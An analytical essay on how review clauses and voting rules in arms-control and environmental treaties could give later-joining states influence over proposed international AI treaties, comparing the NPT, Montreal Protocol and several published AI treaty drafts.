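The Outer Space Treaty has no review conference, which has limited how its parties can respond to disputes over weapons in space. When the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, it went to the UN Security Council, where Russia vetoed a resolution in April 2024. Most parties to the treaty had no vote. A review conference would have let them question Russia directly, though Russia could have blocked any conclusion there too.

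### Comparing the treaties

| Treaty | Review interval | Decision rule | Can a review adopt new protocols? | Standing secretariat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | Five years, by practice | Consensus, but a majority can call a negotiating conference | Yes | Small support unit since 2009 | New rules on lasers, mines and civil wars; none on autonomous weapons |
| Environmental Modification Convention | First after five years, then on request | Consensus in practice | No | None | Two reviews, the last in 1992 |
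| Seabed Treaty | First after five years, then if a majority at the last review agrees | Consensus in practice | No | None | Three reviews, the last in 1989 |
| Outer Space Treaty | None | – | – | None of its own; a UN office serves the space committee | Further treaties and orbital positions through other bodies |
| NPT | Five years | Consensus in practice | No | None for reviews | Permanent extension and political commitments |
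| BWC | Five years, by practice | Consensus in practice | No | Small support unit since 2006 | Confidence-building measures, no verification |

Six treaties are too few to measure how much any one feature matters, especially as the features occur together and the treaties deal with very different weapons, but they are enough to disprove some simple claims. The CCW's parties adopted binding rules by consensus in 1995, 1996 and 2001, so requiring consensus does not always prevent such rules. They did so without a support unit, so a permanent office is not essential either. A right to hold reviews also achieves little if the parties do not care enough to use it.

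The comparison within the CCW is the most useful, because Article 8 stayed the same while the results changed. The power to adopt protocols cannot by itself explain the early successes, since later conferences had it too. The laser ban required the major powers to give up little, and they were on unusually good terms in the mid-1990s, whereas in 2026 they were at odds and investing heavily in the weapons under discussion. The cases do not show which of these differences mattered more. They also cannot show whether majority voting would have produced better rules, because no review of these treaties has used a vote to adopt binding limits over a major power's objection.

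## What say would later joiners have under proposed AI treaties?

Most countries have had little part in making international rules on AI. A treaty written by the leading AI powers would therefore start out short of input legitimacy, as the NPT did, and how much say later joiners had would depend on its rules for voting, amendment and review. In the texts published so far, later joiners' powers range from a veto over every amendment to a right to make suggestions.

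### Who makes AI rules

The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by an advisory body to the Secretary-General, examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. The seven G7 countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries, mostly developing ones, belonged to none. The count left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, so it measures exclusion from smaller groups, not from every discussion of AI. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* similarly puts the number of countries without a meaningful voice at over 100, although it describes India and the African Union as active at that year's Paris summit.

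Since then the UN has opened a forum to everyone, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). In its launch statement, carried in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), the UN promised developing countries "full standing to shape outcomes".

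But the Dialogue does not make rules. After its first session, the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote an 18-page summary. The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is supposed to work towards common understandings, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Dialogue has no mandate to meet again after that.

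A separate UN scientific panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. When it presented its first report in Geneva, its co-chairs made no policy recommendations, to avoid politicising the evidence. According to the report, the United States and China matter much more than other governments because the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%.

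The United States and China set up their own talks in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was due to meet by November. The two sides also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither commitment limits AI development, so they are still far from a treaty, but one that began in these talks would have only two drafting states.

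Each power has also formed its own group. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The American-led Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, has 24 signatories. Ten of them joined in June 2026, six months after the founding declaration.

### What the excluded object to

Commentators in Asia quickly criticised the US-China talks. The Jakarta Post's *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (2026) objects that Southeast Asia will use American and Chinese systems in its banks, ports and public services but has "no seat at this bilateral table". The region's capacity to evaluate advanced models is also very uneven. The column therefore calls on Southeast Asian governments to set up their own safeguards instead of waiting for an invitation.

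Indian writers are divided over the US-China talks. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* complains that a private channel does nothing to verify anyone's conduct or include other countries, though it expects competition between the two powers to give India some leverage. Raja Mohan, in *AI is now a great-power game. That poses a test for India*, is more accepting. He compares the talks to those of the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow negotiated rules to reduce their mutual risks and those rules "inevitably affected the rest of the world". He thinks India should welcome any agreement that makes AI less dangerous.

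Dependence on foreign technology is a further worry. The Indian Express' *In great powers’ AI race, New Delhi’s place will depend on capabilities* reports that foreigners briefly lost access to the top American models in June 2026. A government with that experience could see a treaty under which two powers control the supply of chips as a permanent version of the same problem.

These newspaper columns do not represent 118 governments. A declaration launched at the UN in September 2026 is better evidence of official views. Its initial signatories were 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union. According to The Tribune, they included the leaders of Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, as well as Germany, Canada and Australia. They asked the UN to consider a body that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross certain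 thresholds. Neither the United States nor China signed.

Many governments, however, want to obtain AI more than they want to restrain it. In the consultations before the Geneva session, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. EJIL: Talk! identifies universal access to the technology as the recurring theme of the national statements. Non-aligned states have made a similar demand under Article X of the BWC for decades. A treaty that caps the size of AI systems would restrict something these governments want more of, so they would have reason to object to its contents as well as to having had no part in drafting it.

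China could be on both sides of this argument, because it would help write any bilateral treaty but also joins developing countries in the statements of the Group of 77 and China. In Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, a foreign ministry spokesman praises the talks with Washington and asks for a central UN role.

### Does a fair procedure win acceptance?

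In 2019 the political scientists Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg published a survey experiment that tested this on members of the public in four countries in different parts of the world. They varied what respondents read about how international organisations make decisions and what those organisations achieve in economic, security and climate policy. Both procedure and performance affected how legitimate people considered an organisation. Fewer of the tested qualities mattered for security organisations than for economic ones, which is discouraging for a treaty based on fear of dangerous AI.

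The experiment's result is hard to apply to governments. Survey respondents read a short description and risk nothing by disapproving, whereas a foreign ministry has to consider what its neighbours will do, what its allies want and what it would lose by staying out. Malaysia and Nigeria, for example, stayed in the NPT for their own protection despite objecting to its extension in 1995. Public opinion could still matter where a parliament has to ratify the treaty. The experiment gives some reason to expect that a fair procedure would help an AI treaty win domestic support, but not that it would persuade a government whose interests the treaty harmed.

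### The 2023 compute cap

Researchers and campaigners wrote the three treaties discussed here, which would limit advanced AI, and no government has adopted any of them. The earliest, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would ban AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to develop, and would regulate those that take more than 10²¹. It would enter into force once any two states ratified it, and any other state could then join.

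The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the treaty, for the purposes given in the NPT's review clause, and to discuss changes to the two limits. Miotti expects these limits to fall as developers learn to do more with less computing. A state that joined late could attend and propose a lower or higher limit like any other party.

The draft has no voting rule or amendment clause, so it is unclear what would happen next. The Vienna Convention's general rules would fill part of the gap. They entitle every party to help negotiate an amendment, and an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. Formally, this would give later joiners the same standing as founders and more protection than the NPT does, since no group of states would have a special veto.

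This equality might not last, however, because the parties also promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency. The agency would take over adjusting the limits and could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that developers could build human-level AI safely. The draft does not specify who would run the agency or how it would vote. States that were parties at the time of the negotiations would decide, and those that joined later would have to accept the result. A state that did not draft the treaty therefore has a strong reason to join early, since the most important drafting would happen after the treaty was in force.

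### The website treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, has produced two versions of a much more detailed treaty. One, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The drafters admit that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law.

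This version would give later joiners substantial powers. All parties would meet at least once a year, with one vote each, to set overall policy, adopt the budget and elect ten of the 15 members of an executive council. Those ten would serve two-year terms, with seats divided by region. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a guaranteed seat.

No council member would have a veto. Most decisions would need a simple majority, or eight votes if all fifteen members took part, so the ten elected members could outvote the five permanent ones. The permanent members also could not stop a meeting by staying away, because ten members would be a quorum. Neither the NPT nor the BWC gives non-drafting states this much power over day-to-day decisions.

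This council could change technical definitions, the limits on training and the boundaries of banned research by majority vote after only 24 hours of trying for consensus. The agency's director-general could make urgent changes alone for up to thirty days. Work in any country's laboratories could therefore become illegal without that country having voted on the change. The country would still be bound, because it accepted the council's powers when it joined.

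A small state would rarely be on the council. If every UN member joined, 188 countries would compete for the ten elected seats, with five open each year. If they took equal turns, each would serve about once every 38 years. The rest of the time, it would depend on the members elected from its region. The annual conference could reject changes to the treaty's annexes, but it could consider only those the council recommended.

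Amending the main text would be very difficult. Any party could propose an amendment, but a third of the parties would have to support discussing it and every party would have to accept it. The latest joiner would have the same veto as the United States, but any state satisfied with the existing text could also block a change that all the others want. Amendments recommended by the council would follow a faster route, passing unless a party rejects them within 90 days, so a government with few treaty lawyers could lose its veto by missing the deadline.

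The annotations present this as following the NPT. They describe NPT amendments as needing a majority of all the parties, but leave out the nuclear-weapon states' veto. The website treaty is stricter than the NPT but treats its parties more equally.

The parties would hold a review conference every three years, under a clause that repeats the NPT's statement of purpose almost word for word. The clause improves on the NPT by making later reviews automatic, but it gives the review conference no power to decide anything. The annual conference, which controls the budget and elects the council, would be much more useful to a state with a complaint.

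The annotations cite the NPT and BWC review conferences as evidence that parties can strengthen a treaty that is hard to amend. This precedent is weaker than they suggest, because they mention the BWC's confidence-building measures but omit its failed verification protocol and the recent failures of NPT review conferences.

### The institute's paper version

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses many of the same articles but distributes power very differently. Its executive council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and it has no general conference with one vote per state. The council would set policy by consensus and could veto any recommendation from the technical body that runs the system.

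The council could amend the agreement on its own, and amendments would take effect as soon as its members agreed. Other parties could send recommendations, which the council would have to consider but could reject. These parties could not refuse an amendment, even one that added to their duties. A later joiner would therefore have less formal protection than under the NPT, whose amendments apply only to states that ratify them.

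The paper keeps the review every three years and its NPT wording, but the council would convene the conference and the other parties would be "invited to participate". The conference could not overrule the council or require it to respond. A commentary on the revision process still says that changes need "substantial support from the parties". The same sentence is accurate in the website treaty, but the paper requires only two governments to agree.

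The two powers would also control much of how the agreement was applied inside other countries. Any training run above 10²² operations, a hundredth of the level at which the agreement bans training, would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Both council members would have to consent to an inspection of a suspected secret site, so either could block an inspection of its own. A smaller state could request an inspection, or ask another party for a clarification, which that party would have five days to provide. The technical body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing.

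Smaller states would gain one financial advantage, because the council's members would pay for the regular budget. The website treaty would instead charge all parties on a scale based on UN contributions.

Scher and colleagues argue that having few decision-makers makes the agreement quicker to adjust. This is true, but the website treaty also allows urgent changes by one official and a majority vote after a day, so speed does not require a council of two. Their stronger argument is that the council should reflect "underlying geopolitical realities". Neither the United States nor China is likely to let eight other governments decide what its largest companies may build. The website treaty would be fairer to later joiners, but it would be harder to get the two essential states to sign it.

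Under the paper's proposal, the council could expand to include states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. That might help Japan or the Netherlands, where companies make essential chip-manufacturing equipment, but not Kenya. The paper gives no timetable or criteria for adding members. MIRI's *Summary* describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the United States and China.

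### The cost of leaving or staying out

Both MIRI versions would also make it harder for a dissatisfied state to gain influence by threatening to leave. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and the same justification that the NPT requires. During that year, it would have to hand over or disable every cluster of AI chips above a modest size (worth roughly $500,000 in 2025). After it left, other states could still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

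Countries that never joined would face the same risk, and the parties would deny them large chip clusters. The drafters have a serious reason for this, since they believe a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, in which case no country can be allowed to opt out. But a state's signature is weaker evidence that it accepts the treaty's authority when it has less freedom to refuse. Such a state has a stronger claim to a vote than one that could safely stay outside, but the version of the treaty in the paper doesn't give it a vote.

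### The Council of Europe convention

In May 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, adopted an AI treaty with a much narrower purpose. Non-members such as the United States, Japan and Mexico also took part in the negotiations. The March draft, *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used. It excludes national defence and sets no limit on how powerful a system may be.

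Joining would be the hardest part for an outsider. Under the draft, a state that is not a Council of Europe member and did not take part in the negotiations can join only by invitation, after the convention enters into force. Every existing party must consent, so one hostile government could block an applicant. The other three texts have no such barrier.

A later joiner could propose amendments and could veto any amendment, because one takes effect only when all parties have accepted it. But the Committee of Ministers must approve an amendment first, and only members of the Council of Europe sit on that committee. A Latin American or African party therefore could not get an amendment adopted without European support.

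The organisation's secretary general convenes the conference of the parties when necessary, not at fixed intervals, and must do so if a majority of the parties asks. The conference can consider amendments, help settle disputes and recommend how to interpret the convention. If all the parties agreed on such a recommendation, it could count as a subsequent agreement under the Vienna Convention. However, the parties have to adopt the conference's rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force, so most later joiners would inherit voting rules they had not discussed.

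A state can leave with three months' notice and without giving a reason, so the European control over amendments is less serious than it would be in a treaty that a state could not safely leave.

### What a later joiner could do

| Text | Propose | Block | Decide | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap (2023) | New limits, at the yearly conference | Its own acceptance of an amendment, under general treaty law | Unclear until the parties create an agency | Yearly |
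| Website treaty | Any amendment, if a third of parties support discussing it | Any amendment | One vote on policy, the budget and council elections | Every three years, besides the yearly conference |
| MIRI paper | Recommendations only | Nothing | Nothing, unless the council admits it | Every three years, by invitation |
| Council of Europe draft | Any amendment | Any amendment | A part in recommendations on interpretation | No fixed interval |

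The review clause is a poor guide to how much influence a later joiner would have. The two MIRI texts provide for a review every three years in almost the same words, but one lets every party vote on policy and the other lets only council members vote. More frequent meetings don't guarantee influence either, since Miotti's yearly conference might lose its main task to an agency.

Many governments might also care less about a vote than about what the treaty offered in return for limits on AI. Miotti's draft commits the parties to work on distributing the benefits of safe AI globally, but sets no amounts or deadlines. The website treaty allows voluntary contributions for capacity-building. The paper version includes access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as a possible incentive to join. None of the three gives a developing country a definite amount of computing power, training or money,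 although governments ranked capacity-building first in the UN's consultations.

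## What kind of review clause would give later joiners leverage over an AI treaty?

A review clause gives later joiners leverage if they can use it to withhold something the drafting states want, or to adopt something the drafting states would rather avoid. The NPT and BWC clauses guarantee only a meeting, so they give later joiners little power to do either. States drafting an AI treaty could choose stronger provisions, most of which other treaties already use.

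### What each voting rule allows

In a hypothetical treaty with five drafting states and 100 states that joined later, a consensus rule would let any one of the 105 block any decision. The joiners could stop changes they dislike but couldn't obtain anything the drafting states oppose. A simple majority would be 53 votes, so the joiners could tighten a limit even if all five drafting states voted against it. A double majority would require more than half of each group, or three drafting states and 51 joiners, so neither group could act without the other.

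The table assumes that every party votes. The fourth column shows how many joiners it takes to block a proposal that all five drafting states support.

| Rule | Votes needed | Can joiners decide alone? | Joiners needed to block | Drafting states needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objection from any party | No | 1 | 1 |
| Simple majority | 53 | Yes, with 53 | 53 | Five are not enough |
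| Two-thirds | 70 | Yes, with 70 | 36 | Five are not enough |
| Double majority | 3 drafting states and 51 joiners | No | 50 | 3 |
| Two-thirds plus double majority | 70, including 3 drafting states and 51 joiners | No | 36 | 3 |

The hundred joiners would rarely vote together, since many would be allies of a drafting state or depend on its technology. Under a simple majority, the five drafting states and 48 friendly joiners could impose a new duty on the other 52. Majority rule worked much like this in 1995, when most NPT parties sided with the nuclear-weapon states in supporting the treaty's permanent extension.

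A double majority would mainly protect the drafting states. It would barely help the dissenters, because the drafting states would need the support of 51 joiners instead of 48. Adding a two-thirds requirement would do more for the joiners, because the drafting states would then need 65.

### The Montreal Protocol's adjustment rule

The closest precedent for the last rule in the table is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Adding a new chemical to the Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. But the parties can change the permitted amounts of chemicals already listed through a quicker procedure called an adjustment.

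Under the Montreal Protocol text published by Japan's economy ministry, METI, the secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment six months before the meeting. The parties must first try to reach consensus, and if they fail they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote "as a last resort". According to the treaty language quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, the decision binds all parties and normally takes effect six months after the official notice. A government that voted against the adjustment must still comply or leave the treaty.

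In the 1987 version, the two-thirds majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured industrial countries. The parties replaced this condition in London in June 1990. Under the new text, in the UN Environment Programme's *The London Amendment (1990)*, an adjustment needs a two-thirds majority overall, plus separate majorities of the developing countries with low consumption and of the other parties.

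Developing countries obtained this because the existing parties needed them. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that 54 parties attended, along with 42 states that had not joined, including China and India. The parties accounted for over 90 per cent of production and consumption of the controlled chemicals. But UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, pointed out that a hundred UN members had still not joined, and that two of them had over a third of the world's people. If those countries had industrialised using the same chemicals, they could have cancelled out much of the reduction. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

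The London meeting also gave developing countries leverage that does not depend on votes. It created a fund to pay the extra costs of compliance and amended the treaty to recognize that their capacity to comply depends on receiving the promised money and technology. A country that has taken all practicable steps but still can't comply because the help was inadequate may notify the secretariat. The parties then cannot use the non-compliance procedure against it until they have met to consider the case. The amendment also required the parties to review developing countries' situation by 1995 and allowed them to revise the schedule for those countries.

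UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments in 1990, 1992, 1995 and 1997, and more followed. The parties adopted all of them by consensus. The possibility of a vote probably helped, since a lone objector could be outvoted, but the history doesn't prove it. Manufacturers were also developing substitutes for the chemicals, which made each cut cheaper to accept.

Frontier AI companies have no comparable substitute for large training runs, and the drafting states may need the joiners less than the ozone treaty's parties did. If an AI treaty copied the 1987 rule and required the majority to represent half of the world's computing power, the United States would probably have a veto because of its large share. Under the 1990 rule, an objector among the five would need two others to block a decision.

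Later joiners could still withhold their cooperation. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) suggests that effectiveness may be the strongest argument for wider involvement in AI governance, because dangerous actors can move or hide their location. A government that refused to inspect data centres on its territory could weaken the treaty's limits even if all five drafting states observed them. Such a refusal would matter more if developers learned to build dangerous systems with fewer chips.

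A version of the compliance rule could suit an AI treaty too. Joiners might have to declare their chips and admit inspectors only if the drafting states provided the promised money, training and access to computing. However, a government could use a dispute about aid as an excuse to build a prohibited system. The drafting states could prevent this by applying the condition to reporting duties but never to the limit on training.

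### Would the leading powers accept binding votes?

The United States refused to join the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea partly because of its strong review clause. The clause provided for a conference to review the convention's system of deep-seabed mining fifteen years after commercial production began. If the conference could not agree within five years, three-quarters of the parties could adopt amendments, which would bind all parties once three-quarters had ratified them. President Reagan objected that this would bind the United States without the Senate's consent. In 1994 other governments agreed not to apply these provisions, but the United States still has not joined.

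Yet the United States joined the Montreal Protocol, whose adjustments also bind parties that vote against them. One difference is that an adjustment changes the quantities of listed chemicals, whereas the seabed conference could have redesigned an entire economic system. The drafting states of an AI treaty might similarly accept votes on the size of a permitted training run or on inspection procedures if those votes could not change the treaty's purposes or create new kinds of duty.

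Even a double majority may be too much for governments that consider advanced AI vital to their security. A simple majority would let 53 joiners overrule all five drafting states, and neither the United States nor China seems likely to sign on those terms. Under a double majority, two drafting states could not block a decision that the other three supported. If those two were the United States and China, they would probably refuse that rule as well. The clause could require four drafting states instead of three, but then any two could block a decision, and the joiners' leverage would be closer to what they have under consensus.

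### A fixed term and a renewal vote

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a five-year term for a limit on the computing power used for training, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

An AI treaty could have a fixed term, as some arms control treaties do. START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had a fifteen-year term and could be extended five years at a time. Its successor, New START, had a ten-year term and could be extended by up to five years. Finke considers a fixed term simple to verify but a poor guide to whether AI has become safe. Developers who expected the limit to lapse could spend the final months preparing much larger projects, and interested parties would know when to lobby.

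Another weakness of a renewal vote is that it gives later joiners leverage only if the drafting states want the treaty to continue. The NPT's deadline gave its later joiners influence because the nuclear-weapon states wanted to keep that treaty. The drafting states of an AI treaty would be restraining their own companies, and after five years they might prefer to stop. If 53 joiners then threatened to vote against renewal, they would be offering to end limits the drafting states no longer wanted and to give up their own protection.

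A renewal vote also makes a safety treaty fragile even when most parties support it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, was similarly fragile because, after a minimum term, any one party could end it for all of them with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934. If AI is as dangerous as supporters of a treaty believe, a lapse of even a few months might allow a training run whose effects nobody could undo.

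One solution would be to make the safety limits permanent but have the drafting states' privileges expire. Their reserved council seats or special access to inspection data, for example, could end after six years unless a majority of joiners renewed them. The drafting states would regularly have to seek joiners' votes, but a failed vote would not legalise a dangerous system. The Montreal Protocol also has a time-limited privilege, but it is for qualifying developing countries, which can delay the controls for ten years.

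The drafting states might refuse to sign without permanent privileges, or threaten to leave if they lost them. Having to defend a withdrawal in public would deter them somewhat, but perhaps not enough. It would therefore be better for the review clause to apply first to two or three privileges that they value but don't consider essential, rather than to control of the whole inspection system.

### Three years is a long time in AI

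Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, both estimate that this length doubles about every four months. METR, the research organisation that developed the measure, found a slower average doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025.

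| Time between reviews | Doublings at four months | Growth at four months | Growth at seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 3 | 8 times | About 3 times |
| Three years | 9 | 512 times | About 35 times |
| Five years | 15 | 32,768 times | About 380 times |

At the faster rate, if AI systems could complete one-hour tasks at one review, they could complete 512-hour tasks three years later, or about thirteen weeks of full-time work. After five years, they could complete tasks that take about sixteen years of full-time work.

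These calculations extend the trend far beyond anything researchers have measured. METR considers its results above sixteen hours unreliable with its current tasks. Most of those tasks involve software and have clear success criteria, unlike much of what people do at work. Developers could also run short of chips, electricity or money. A treaty that limited training would slow progress too, though Finke expects better data and algorithms to keep improving AI under such a limit. Progress could also accelerate if AI systems did more of the AI research. But even at seven months per doubling, delegates at a five-yearly review would probably be judging a very different technology from the one discussed at the previous review.

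Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their three-year interval may need to be shorter. Yearly meetings like those Miotti proposed would keep the limits more up to date with the technology, but they are expensive for small foreign ministries, some of which can barely staff existing meetings. BWC parties have also met every year for most of the past two decades without the power to decide much. A sensible compromise would be a short yearly meeting with authority over the technical limits and a full review every three years.

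The time a proposal takes to go through also matters. An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol normally takes at least a year, with six months before the meeting and six months after it. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow eightfold in that time.

### Special conferences

Parties could also hold a review after a particular event, such as a serious accident or the discovery of a dangerous ability in an AI system. This would avoid unnecessary meetings, but the parties would have to agree that the event had happened, and the state where it happened might hide the evidence. Finke raises a related problem with letting governments relax a limit if no accidents occur. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause accidents deliberately, and a period without accidents under restrictions is weak evidence that AI would be safe without them.

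A simpler trigger is a request from a set number of parties, with no need to prove anything. The BWC's 1994 Special Conference needed a request from a majority, which would be 53 parties in the invented treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 sets the threshold at one-third, which would be 35 there. The joiners could reach either number without a drafting state, and they could still reach the lower one if half of them held back for fear of offending a powerful ally.

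The Chemical Weapons Convention also shows what a special session can do when it can vote. Britain and its allies secured such a session in June 2018, after chemical attacks in Syria and the use of a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. The parties voted 82 to 24 to have the treaty's secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia opposed the decision but could not block it. The United States, Britain and France led the majority, so this was not a victory of small states over large ones. But it shows that a large treaty can survive a contested vote, although relations among its parties have been bitter since.

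A low threshold for calling a special conference could lead to repeated conferences on the same complaint. Allowing no more than one a year would limit the burden. But the right to call a conference would be worth much less if decisions required consensus, as they do under the BWC.

### Technical annexes and an elected council

Treaties often put numbers and definitions in annexes, which the parties can change more easily than the main text. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model. Its 41-member council examines each proposed technical change. If the council recommends adoption and no party objects within 90 days, the change takes effect for everyone. If a party objects, all the parties decide at their next conference, by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus. In 2019 the parties used this procedure to add Novichok nerve agents, the type used in Salisbury,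 to the list of chemicals under the tightest controls.

The council's composition is also a useful compromise. Each region chooses its members for two-year terms, and some seats go to countries with large chemical industries. The leading powers have kept their seats in practice, but they have no permanent right to them. An AI treaty could similarly reserve seats for the countries with the most computing power and let later joiners elect the rest.

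Technical changes can have large political effects. If a council lowered the maximum size of a training run from 10²⁴ operations to 10²³, it would change only one digit in an annex, but it might force the most important laboratory in a middle-sized country to close. Most joiners would have no representative on the council. The 90-day objection period gives them some protection, but a dangerous discovery might require the council to act sooner.

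The treaty could let the council make urgent changes that take effect immediately but lapse after six months unless the full conference confirms them. A joiner might still have to obey a rule it had opposed during those six months. In return, it would get a vote on whether the rule became permanent, and the council would have to justify the change to states that had no part in making it.

### Making the drafting states answer questions

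Later joiners can't judge whether the drafting states are complying unless those states disclose what their companies and armed forces are doing. At the 2026 NPT review, the nuclear-weapon states weakened a proposed duty to discuss their reports. An AI treaty could include such a duty in its main text, so that states would not have to agree to it again at each review.

The World Trade Organization reviews the trade policies of its four largest traders every three years, of the next sixteen every five years and of most other members every seven. The secretariat writes its own report, and other members send written questions. An AI treaty could set the interval by computing power. Members would then question the drafting states most often, and a country without large data centres would have very little work to do.

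A government could give vague answers and claim the details were secret. An independent report from the secretariat would at least let other parties ask about specific facilities, and the secretariat could publish a list of unanswered questions. Reporting on trade is much less sensitive than reporting on AI systems with military uses, so the precedent gives only limited grounds for optimism.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) would go further, with continuous assessments of each country's participation in AI governance. The results would affect countries' international reputations and are meant to discourage arbitrary withdrawal. Finke also treats reputation as the main reason for great powers to comply when the other parties cannot switch off their chips. But reputation has limits as a sanction. The United States declined to attend its own review at the UN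 Human Rights Council in November 2025. An assessment of participation could also embarrass poor countries that miss meetings for lack of staff, while giving good marks to a drafting state that attends every meeting but makes no concessions. It would be fairer to assess how well each state had carried out its particular obligations.

The two papers differ on withdrawal from the treaty. Finke recommends letting a party leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, mainly so that it could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. Four months is also the fastest that a major AI data centre has been built so far. Easier withdrawal would strengthen a later joiner's complaints, because the other parties would have to take more seriously the risk that it might leave. But it would also make leaving easier for the drafting states, whose departure would do far more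 damage.

### Staff and scientific advice

A vote on technical limits is little use to a government that cannot tell where the limits should be. The Montreal Protocol addresses this by requiring regular expert assessments of the science, technology and costs, so a small country can negotiate from the same figures as the United States. *Adjustments agreed at the Ninth Meeting of the Parties* records that the parties made their 1997 decision "on the basis of the assessments".

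The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would give later joiners much less. Its technical body would test AI models and use the results to judge whether the limits needed changing. Parties other than the United States and China might get only a summary of the results. A government that suspected a limit was too high would then have to argue without the evidence. The treaty could instead give every party the same results, after removing trade secrets and instructions that would help someone build a weapon. It could also pay for joiners' experts to take part.

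Scientific advice will not remove political disagreement. Finke notes that governments may weigh unemployment against the risk of catastrophe differently from an expert council, or be more or less cautious overall. They might see a council with power over the limits as a threat to their sovereignty and refuse to join. It would be safer for the experts to recommend changes and the parties to vote on them. If the treaty also required a vote on every recommendation within a few months, a drafting state could not block one by keeping it off the agenda.

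All of this needs permanent staff. An AI secretariat would have to be much larger than the BWC's support unit, because it would test models, analyse declarations and write reports on powerful governments. The drafting states would probably pay for most of it and could threaten to withhold the money. Setting contributions for several years at a time would reduce that risk.

### Could reviews loosen the limits?

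Review conferences usually appeal to people who want stronger treaties, but a body that can lower a limit can normally raise it too. Scher and colleagues argue that their agreement would resist short-term pressure to relax its provisions because the United States and China would both have to consent. But if companies in both countries pressured their governments at the same time, no other party could stop the two governments from relaxing the provisions.

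Giving joiners a vote would add a safeguard. In the invented treaty, a double majority would let 50 joiners block a proposal to relax the limit even if all five drafting states wanted it. But joiners that want more access to AI might not use that power. They could see a higher limit as an economic opportunity, especially if a drafting state offered them computing power in exchange for their votes.

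The treaty could make its limits easier to tighten than to relax. Tightening might require three drafting states and 51 joiners, while relaxation might require two-thirds of each group, or four drafting states and 67 joiners. Finke's analysis suggests that some companies or governments may want to keep a limit after it has stopped being useful, and people would then lose the benefits of AI that had become safe to build. That risk seems worth accepting for systems that could cause irreversible harm, but the case is weaker for limits on ordinary commercial uses.

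### The first draft still matters

Even good voting rules leave the drafting states with an advantage, because those states choose the rules. Under the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, for example, every party would normally have to accept a fundamental change to the voting procedures. A joiner that thought the council's makeup was unfair could be outvoted on definitions every year and still have almost no chance of changing the council.

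Attempts to keep talks manageable can reproduce the "glaring absence" of leadership from poorer regions that *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) acknowledges that wide participation can make effective decisions harder, and it supports including views from poorer regions. Yet its possible list for the main track has fifteen countries and the European Union, with none from Africa or Latin America. The proposal is for summits, and an absent country can ignore a summit's outcome more easily than a treaty enforced against outsiders.

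The ozone negotiations suggest a partial remedy. According to UNEP's *Report Of The First Session Of The Third Meeting*, three states that had not joined took part in informal talks in March 1990 on changing the Protocol. Eleven such states made statements at the London meeting that June. States outside the treaty could therefore influence the new voting rule and the fund before deciding whether to join.

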